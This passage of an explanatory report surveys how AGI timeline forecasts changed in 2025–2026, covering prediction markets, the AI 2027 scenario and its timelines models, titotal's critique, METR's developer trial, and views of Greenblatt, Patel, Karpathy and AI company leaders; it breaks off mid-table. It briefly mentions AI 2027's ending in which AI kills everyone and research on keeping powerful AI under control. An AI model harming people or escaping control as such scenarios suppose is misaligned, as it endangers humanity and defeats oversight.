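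By April, the price was 15% for "before 2027", 26% for "before 2028" and 44% for "before 2030", according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. If the cumulative probability kept rising at its average rate for 2028 and 2029, it would reach 50% in about September 2030.

PredictStreet treats 42% as the chance that OpenAI will achieve AGI, as the contract's title suggests, but the rules require only an announcement. In spring 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2028 at 26%, while Manifold traders put the chance that any company would achieve it by then at 15%. If both prices were right, there was at least an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce something that Manifold's moderators would not accept as AGI.

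### Why the prices can mislead

A long-term market can stay mispriced because correcting it ties up traders' money for years. Suppose that in April 2026 a trader thought the chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was 30%, while the market put it at 44%. A No share cost about 56 cents, and the trader would expect it to be worth 70 cents on average at the end of 2029. That is a return of about 6% a year before fees, hardly enough to justify the risk. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a member of the Manifold team acknowledged the problem and mentioned loans to traders as a possible remedy.

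One Manifold trader argued that the only reasonable bet on AGI is No, because winnings would be worthless in a world with AGI. Anyone who thinks this way will pay less for a Yes share than their real probability would justify, which pushes the price down. Traders' lack of interest in correcting small probabilities probably pushes it up, so it's hard to know the direction of the overall error.

Manifold uses play money, which weakens the incentive to be careful, although the site reports that its probabilities are on average within 4 percentage points of the truth. That record is little evidence of accuracy in markets that take decades to resolve. Some traders are AI models. In February 2026, an account run by three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 posted that forecasting AGI before 2027 was too aggressive.

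According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi employee decides what counts, while Polymarket relies on a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency, who lose their stake if they vote with the minority. That gives them a reason to vote for the answer they expect others to choose.

OpenAI tested the wording in September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Spyglass, 2026). The statement was unclear enough that someone asked whether it was a formal declaration. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concluded that AGI was here, using criteria the research firm had written in August 2025. It quotes critics who called the claim about Astra "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

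OpenAI's reasons for making an announcement have changed too. Under its earlier agreement with Microsoft, AGI, which the two companies reportedly defined as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits, would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* describes a new deal in autumn 2025 that gave Microsoft access even to models meant for OpenAI's internal use and left it free to pursue AGI with competitors. Value the Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* dates the end of the AGI agreement to April 2026. Changes like these can move the price of a contract on an AGI announcement without any news about what AI can do.

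### The AGI Timelines Dashboard

The AGI Timelines Dashboard combines questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into a single forecast. Averaging several sources reduces the effect of one careless trader or one quiet month, but these questions cover different events. For "before 2028", Kalshi's 26% is the chance that OpenAI announces AGI and Manifold's 15% is the chance that anyone builds it, so their average of about 20% measures neither. The dashboard is convenient for checking the general mood, but the separate questions are better for working out why a forecast moved.

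## The authors of AI 2027 and their timelines models

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, have recorded their median AGI forecasts for years, usually with a reason for each change. Unlike Metaculus medians, theirs don't shift when new forecasters join. But Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and influence each other, so their forecasts aren't independent.

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. OpenBrain automates its coding early in 2027, uses the automated coders to speed up its research, and has superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) by the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which humanity survives. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote much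 of the prose. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

The scenario is set in the authors' modal year rather than their median. When they started the first draft in January 2024, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects their past statements. The medians below use the group's expert-level definition of AGI.

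| Date of forecast | Forecaster | AGI median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2032 (from 2035) | Early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI scored higher than he expected on a test of research engineering |
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | No change since December 2022 |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | Mainly the "benchmarks and gaps" argument described below; he suspected that slower gains from pretraining had also shaped his intuitions |
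| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | The finished models gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose analysis he broadly shared |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario |
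| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Intermediate results from a new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | The finished new model, which he trusted over his intuition |
| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |

If we read a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year, as the group does, Kokotajlo's expected wait for AGI grew from two and a half years in January 2025 to nearly five a year later. Lifland's grew from about six years in April to nine. The fact that AGI didn't arrive in 2025 explains little of this. In April Lifland gave even a superhuman coder, an easier milestone than AGI, less than a 10% chance of arriving in 2025, so ruling out that year could have changed his forecast only slightly.

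The lengthening was still small compared with the earlier shortening. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, and Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018.

### The time-horizon model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained the modelling behind the scenario's date. They forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of this AI for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

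The simpler of their two models, "time-horizon extension", continues the trend in METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five. These were the main inputs:

- The horizon starts at 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- It doubles every 4.5 months at first, a compromise between METR's long-run trend of seven months and the 3.5 months it found for 2024 onwards.
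- A superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10 years according to Lifland, or a month and a half according to Jurkovic.
- Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth is "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Most of the remaining probability went to a constant doubling time.
- Making the coder fast and cheap enough takes another four months. About one month comes off because companies have better models than the ones they have released.
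- AI speeds up AI research along the way.

Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks come with clear feedback and its human testers don't know the projects.

Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, that is 73 months, or until April 2031. If each doubling takes $r = 0.9$ times as long as the one before and the first takes $T_0$, then $n$ doublings take

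$$T_0\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = T_0\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

which is about 37 months here, or until April 2028.

These dates don't include AI's help with research. With that included and every input at its median, the model gave September 2028 for constant doubling and January 2027 for the superexponential version. Both results imply that AI's help sped up progress by an average factor of about 1.8. An error in this component could therefore move the date by years, and the component did contain an error.

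### Benchmarks and gaps

The second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added the time from there to a superhuman coder. Lifland's estimates of the gaps, in months at the 2024 rate of progress, were 18 for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. They add up to about three and a half years, but AI's help with research shortens this in the model.

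AI 2027 also includes estimates from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. These are the resulting medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
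| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

FutureSearch disagreed most about feedback, putting that gap at 18 months instead of 6. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour while human experts checked about 3 times, so the agents might struggle on work without a score to check. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives more exact medians of January 2032 from the model and November 2033 overall.

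Lifland's overall median was two or three years later than the median from his models because he thought the models might be flawed or leave out something important. Readers who saw only the scenario and its graphs could easily miss this.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after reading the code as well as the text. Most of the objections concern the superexponential curve. Under the formula above, infinitely many doublings take only $T_0/(1-r)$, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 wherever it starts. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

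titotal also ran the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a research speed of about 0.6 times normal, as though AI assistance had been holding researchers back. And although the authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, the simulation didn't use it. The forecasters had entered their own dates for matching the best humans. Lifland replied that the curve had "informed" them.

The most general objection was that METR's 11 data points can't determine the shape of the trend. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each that matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

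Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first said the critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median, then edited their reply to say it plausibly would. They published their full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December. They had meant to interpolate the *extra* research speed due to AI, but the code interpolated the total speed. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the model therefore had AI research running at 3.06 times normal speed instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this bug alone pushed the model's forecast for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

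All the fixes, including those suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from the time-horizon model with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors said such corrections were normal in a young field, which is fair, but a change of more than two years is large for a model whose original median was less than two and a half years away.

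They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They also argued that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two. As for the nanoseconds, they replied that a weaker AI should also start with a slower doubling time, and that the Reddit user had left the doubling time unchanged.

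That last reply is reasonable. The argument about infinite horizons is less useful for forecasting because it doesn't show when the curve bends. If it bends only at horizons of several years, an exponential would be a good guide until coding is nearly automated. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial at horizons between weeks and months, and he acknowledged that the formula was too aggressive for shorter tasks.

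### METR's trial with programmers

In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial that tested whether AI was already speeding up programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

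Lifland cited this "downlift" as one reason for moving his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. The trial was relevant because his models assumed that AI already sped up research slightly, but it was narrow. It tested early-2025 tools on people who had worked on their projects for years, and such people have the least to gain from an assistant that has never seen the project. The finding about self-assessment may stay relevant longer, because many later estimates of AI's usefulness come from asking its users.

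By contrast, METR later estimated that AI was making developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought the true figure was higher because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both April models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates the automation of AI research in stages.

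The model first projects the leading company's computing power, staff and software improvements. Together these determine "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, the time horizon rises until it is long enough for an "automated coder", AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

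The next stage is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Coding alone isn't enough to automate research, because each experiment uses scarce computing power. Once AI also matches people at choosing experiments, it can do the research itself. In the last stage, its improvements lead to superintelligence. How long this takes depends on whether better AI finds further improvements faster than they become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster.

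At the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo entered 3 years as the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder, while Lifland entered about 125 years. Kokotajlo's overall median for that milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its main criticism is that one parameter of the larger model, which determines whether doublings get easier, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo similarly found that, with his own inputs, a plain exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034, though only to 2030 if he assumed the recent doubling time of about four months.

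### Did new evidence cause the delay?

With median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is about five years later than the old time-horizon model's forecast with superexponential growth (January 2027) and a little over three years later than its forecast without it (September 2028). The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference using Lifland's inputs and named a change in modelling as the biggest reason.

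| Change | Approximate delay in years |
|---|---|
| Measured 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied | 0.6 |
| Other revised inputs, mostly about time horizons | 0.4 |
| AI helps research less before coding is fully automated | 2 |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 |

The two-year item corrects the bug that titotal found and a deeper mistake. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, but in practice the easy improvements run out.

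Only the first row is clearly new evidence about AI, and it accounts for about an eighth of the total. The projections for computing power and staff may also reflect things the group learned during 2025. Even if we also count that whole year and all the other revised inputs, new evidence accounts for two of the five years, which supports the claim that modelling mattered more.

Only part of the five-year delay comes from the new model. The comparison starts from the uncorrected April model, and correcting it had already moved its median from August 2027 to November 2029, close to half of the delay. Lifland had published a large part of those corrections by June.

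The claim also fits Lifland better than Kokotajlo. Lifland gave modelling as a reason both times he moved his forecast later in 2025. Kokotajlo had already moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2029 by the end of August, after talking to Greenblatt, and by November he was saying the world was running behind the scenario. The December model added at most a few months to his median.

He still felt intuitively that an automated coder was less than five years away, but he decided that the model was more likely to be right. He kept his median and widened the distribution, with a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it still wouldn't exist in 2050. He also thought that a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning (the training that produces reasoning models) as quickly as they had since 2024.

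### How newspapers reported the change

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters had moved their predictions later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year, 2027, with a result the new model gave using median inputs. Such a comparison can show a delay even if the forecasters' views haven't changed.

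The newspapers also presented results based on Lifland's inputs, which the model's website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own AGI median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

The mistake was easy to make because the scenario is called *AI 2027*, 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median until two months before publication, and the group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or new modes prominently. Even a sympathetic commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog described the change as four years, from 2027 to 2031, and said the group had lost some trust as a result. Kokotajlo told another reader that at publication his median had been 2028 and Lifland's had been in the early 2030s. The newspapers were still right that both forecasts had moved later, and a delay of about four years is close to correct for Lifland's AGI median.

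### The reversal in 2026

Three months after publishing the new model, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives the group's views as of April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts them at roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

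This time the main reason was new data. METR had revised its measurements, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown likely, but none had appeared, though only a few months had passed. The group also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

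Part of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift came from a judgment about Opus 4.6, which impressed him so much that he lowered the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or at most six months if each takes four months, so it accounts for up to a third of the shift. Most of the rest comes from faster measured growth.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

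The next update, in August, changed the dates little but relied less on time horizons. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if only someone measured it regularly. The AI Futures Project now did this with the evidence available. If $U$ is the current speed of AI-assisted programmers relative to unassisted ones, $U_{AC}$ is the figure at which coding counts as automated, and the extra speed $U - 1$ doubles every $D$ months, the remaining time is

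$$D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives about 21 months, or spring 2028. The current speed-up is the hardest of these to pin down. This is what happens to the date if only that input changes:

| Current speed-up | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR, low estimate | Spring 2030 |
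| 1.2 | METR, high estimate | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

The developers in METR's study had overestimated their own speed, and Anthropic's staff may well have done the same. The AI Futures Project accepted this but argued that a steady bias wouldn't create a rising trend. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed doubled about every two months. After allowing for an unusually strong model at the end of the period, the group estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo used five out of deference to colleagues. The two survey figures aren't quite comparable, however, because the first is a median from 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

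The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters would expect when coding is automated. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The same people chose the inputs for each method, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before setting his inputs for it. He again placed his own median later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than in 2025.

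The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Earlier forecasts had left this unclear, though some of the group already assumed it. For anyone who had previously allowed for regulation, the new condition alone would make the forecast date earlier.

### Grading the scenario

The group also estimated how fast each quantity they could measure had changed compared with its pace in *AI 2027*. In April the overall figure was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put an automated coder in 2028. By August it was 70–90%, depending on which measures the group included and how they averaged them. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

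Some of the improvement from April to August came from changes to the grading method, so not all of the difference between the two grades reflects faster progress. The group dropped old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and split its estimate of AI's effect on research into one for public models and one for internal models.

A single percentage also doesn't show which parts of the story came true. The AI Futures Project thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI companies into a national project. Security at the leading American companies was also worse than in the story, and the largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. For a forecast of AGI, the coding predictions matter most, since public attention has little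 direct effect on what AI can do.

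## Individual researchers and company leaders

The AI Futures Project attributed most of the 2025 delay in its forecasts to better modelling. Ryan Greenblatt, whose analysis had helped persuade Kokotajlo that August, lengthened his own timelines because he had thought AI might leap ahead during 2025, and it hadn't. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems under control. He usually forecasts the full automation of AI research and development, meaning AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers and engineers. That could happen some time before AI matches experts in every other field, so these dates should be somewhat earlier than his dates for AGI would be.

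### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. Companies were about to spend far more on reinforcement learning and might also get much larger training runs to work. In his August post, Greenblatt described what this could have produced by then:

- a 50% time horizon of eight hours
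- nearly full marks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, without extra computing power for each problem
- perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises

GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Companies had scaled up reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, yet no very large jump had followed. Progress was still about 50% faster than the historical rate, but Greenblatt thought this might reflect a single step up with o3, followed by growth near the old rate.

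Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. To reach the 15%, he divided the path into three stages. First, AI has to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He expected the length of tasks AI can complete this reliably to double every 170 days, reaching a month in about four years. He gave only a 25% chance of this happening by the start of 2028, since it would require doublings every 96 days. Next, AI has to automate research engineering completely, for which his median was about two more years. The last stage, from engineering to all of AI research, might take between three months and a year and a half. On these central estimates, the first stage lasts until mid-2029, so full automation before 2029 requires almost everything to go faster than expected.

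Kokotajlo disagreed with Greenblatt mainly about the first two stages. He gave a 35% chance that horizons would grow twice as fast as Greenblatt's trend because longer tasks get progressively easier to add. Greenblatt gave this a 10–15% chance.

No other company had come close to eight hours, and even Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a measured horizon of less than five. That weakens the objection of one reader, who asked whether this was too strong a reaction to a single release, since OpenAI may have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

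### Why the missing jump was evidence

This example uses invented numbers chosen to come out close to Greenblatt's. Suppose there are only two possibilities. In the "fast" world, the new training methods produce sudden large gains, and AI research has a 60% chance of full automation by the start of 2029. In the "steady" world, the old trend continues and the chance is 10%. A forecaster who begins 2025 with 30% on the fast world and 70% on the steady one has an overall forecast of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%.

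A jump by August has a 75% chance in the fast world and a 5% chance in the steady world. August arrives without one. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{fast}\mid\text{no jump}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.25}{0.30 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 0.10$$

| | Chance of the fast world | Chance of full automation by the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 30% | 25% |
| August, no jump | 10% | 15% |
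| August, if there had been a jump | 87% | 53% |

The forecaster had given the jump a 26% chance, and 26% of 53% plus 74% of 15% gives the original 25%. This must hold for any consistent forecaster. Someone who would have shortened their timelines a lot after a jump must lengthen them a little without one, even if they expected no jump.

The example works less well for the later date. If full automation by the start of 2033 has an 80% chance in the fast world and a 37% chance in the steady one, the forecast falls from 50% to 41%, whereas Greenblatt's fell only to 45%. The example leaves out a third possibility, that progress stalls. Greenblatt thought the steady gains of 2025 made it less likely that AI would level off soon after GPT-4, so his longer-range forecast fell less than it otherwise would have.

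### Greenblatt's 2026 revision

By spring 2026 Greenblatt had reversed the change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, one point above his estimate from January 2025. He gave 30% for "parity", a slightly easier milestone at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers and programmers than go back to the AI of 2020. His median for parity was early 2031.

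Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations. He didn't consider that decisive, because some models are bound to do better than expected, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too. He also expected companies to increase their training compute substantially in 2026.

The biggest surprise came from very large software projects whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt wrote a program to coordinate several AI agents on two such projects, each of which would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. They can do this because they write their own tests and improve the program until it passes, so they later correct the occasional bad decision. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on this kind of task was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's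 tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

Most AI research isn't like this, because experiments are expensive and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. Greenblatt found that the agents' judgment was poor in many areas and was improving much more slowly than their other skills. When he gave them a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by adjusting settings rather than finding new ideas. He also called his numbers unstable, and after thinking them over in the week before publication, he had again moved towards longer timelines.

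His median date for AI that dominates top experts is around mid-2034, about three and a half years after his median for parity. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the wait between the two to be only about a year and three quarters. The gap between the medians is longer than this wait because each stage has some chance of taking very long, and those chances accumulate from one stage to the next.

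### Patel on learning from experience

Greenblatt relied on a trend in measured performance, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relied more on his experience of giving AI models ordinary work. By June 2025, Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs and said they never got better at them. A human editor learns over months what the audience likes, whereas a model can pick up some of Patel's preferences within a session but loses them when it ends.

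He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away after the first mistake and handing written notes to the next student. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes were. The missing ability is called continual learning. Patel thought that without it, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, even if companies had years to adapt the models of 2025. Researchers at Anthropic had told him that white-collar work could be automated within five years under the same assumption.

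Patel returned to the subject in December with *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), which starts from the money companies were spending to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is a waste if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He acknowledged that it might be cheaper to teach common skills once than to have every copy learn them, but thought this underestimates how much of any job is specific to one workplace. His example was a biologist he met at a dinner, who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel countered that nobody has to build a training programme for a human assistant each time a lab prepares its slides differently.

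He concluded that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted.

In a comment on Patel's June essay, a co-author of *AI 2027* agreed with much of it but expected continual learning by the end of 2028, because automated coding would speed up the search for it. Patel finds it implausible that AI systems doing research will discover how to learn as well as a child when they can't do so themselves. Greenblatt argued in the same discussion that AI could learn from its own successes and failures much as people do, and that it differed only in degree, needing more examples and judging its own work less reliably. He also thought that most useful tasks had a different bottleneck, since AI still couldn't match what a person does in three hours of programming, which doesn't require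 months of experience on the job.

Later progress in programming supports Greenblatt. Wiblin points out that coding agents became useful at the end of 2025 without any visible progress on continual learning. More data and computing power had made errors at each step rarer, until long chains of steps usually worked. This is weaker evidence about other jobs because, as Patel had noted in June, programming is unusually easy to summarise in text. But AI revenue has also grown faster than Patel expected. He thought it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and in July 2026 Wiblin wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined annual rate of $200 billion by the end of that year.

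Patel wrote in June that working with the models had lengthened his timelines, but he gave no earlier date to compare, so it is hard to count him among the people who moved a date. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December he thought this would take another 5 to 10 years, which is the same forecast given as a range. He expected AGI, which he defined as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge work, within "the next decade or two".

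### Karpathy's decade of agents

In early 2025, executives at OpenAI, Salesforce and other companies called 2025 "the year of agents" (The Information, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said it would instead be the decade of agents. In October he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He already used Claude and Codex every day, but he was complaining about the work they couldn't yet take over. The programmer Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern, which is a much higher standard than a program that uses tools.

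Karpathy had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. AI models were little help. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they were weak at writing code nobody had written before, which is what AI research consists of, and said this was why his timelines were longer than those of people who expect AI to automate its own development soon.

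Karpathy gave less support for the figure of ten years. When Patel asked why it wasn't one year or fifty, he cited some 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail, and said that the problems were difficult but solvable and that "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he was five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions. He presented the decade as a reply to other people's optimism and didn't describe it as a change from an earlier forecast of his own. So although the interview strongly affected the industry's mood, it doesn't show that he lengthened his timeline.

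Two months later, in December 2025, agents were writing 80% of Karpathy's code, whereas in November he had written about 80% of it by hand, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). On 26 December he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Business Today, 2025). He later wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He still complained that the models made wrong assumptions and built on them, rarely asked for clarification, and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

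Karpathy completely reversed his view on programming in these posts, which described his own work with coding tools. People often describe this as a complete reversal overall, but his October forecast was about a digital employee who can take over a job, and he didn't give a new date for that. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that he joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, which brought him closer to the people whose optimism he had criticised.

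### What company leaders said in early 2025

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In an interview the same month, he said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in March that he expected AGI in five to ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the earliest dates, although he prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI.

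The deadlines for some of their nearer predictions have already passed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's statement about agents as missed, which is a little harsh because he said only that it might happen. It also marks as missed Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In July 2026, Wiblin cited Anthropic's figure of 80% for its own code.

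The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how close it is to replacing programmers. In autumn 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code, the company's employees reported working only 20–40% faster. Greenblatt makes this comparison in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and Greenblatt took it to include automating AI research and most white-collar work that people can do remotely.

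Anthropic has expressed varying confidence about when powerful AI will arrive. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 the company told the White House that such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its blog post about that submission was more confident, saying "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post attributed this to Amodei's essay, which had been much more tentative. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt treated this as a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, while his own estimate was 6%.

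To test the prediction before its deadline, he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its original duration.

| Date | What AI at the company would do | Speed of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
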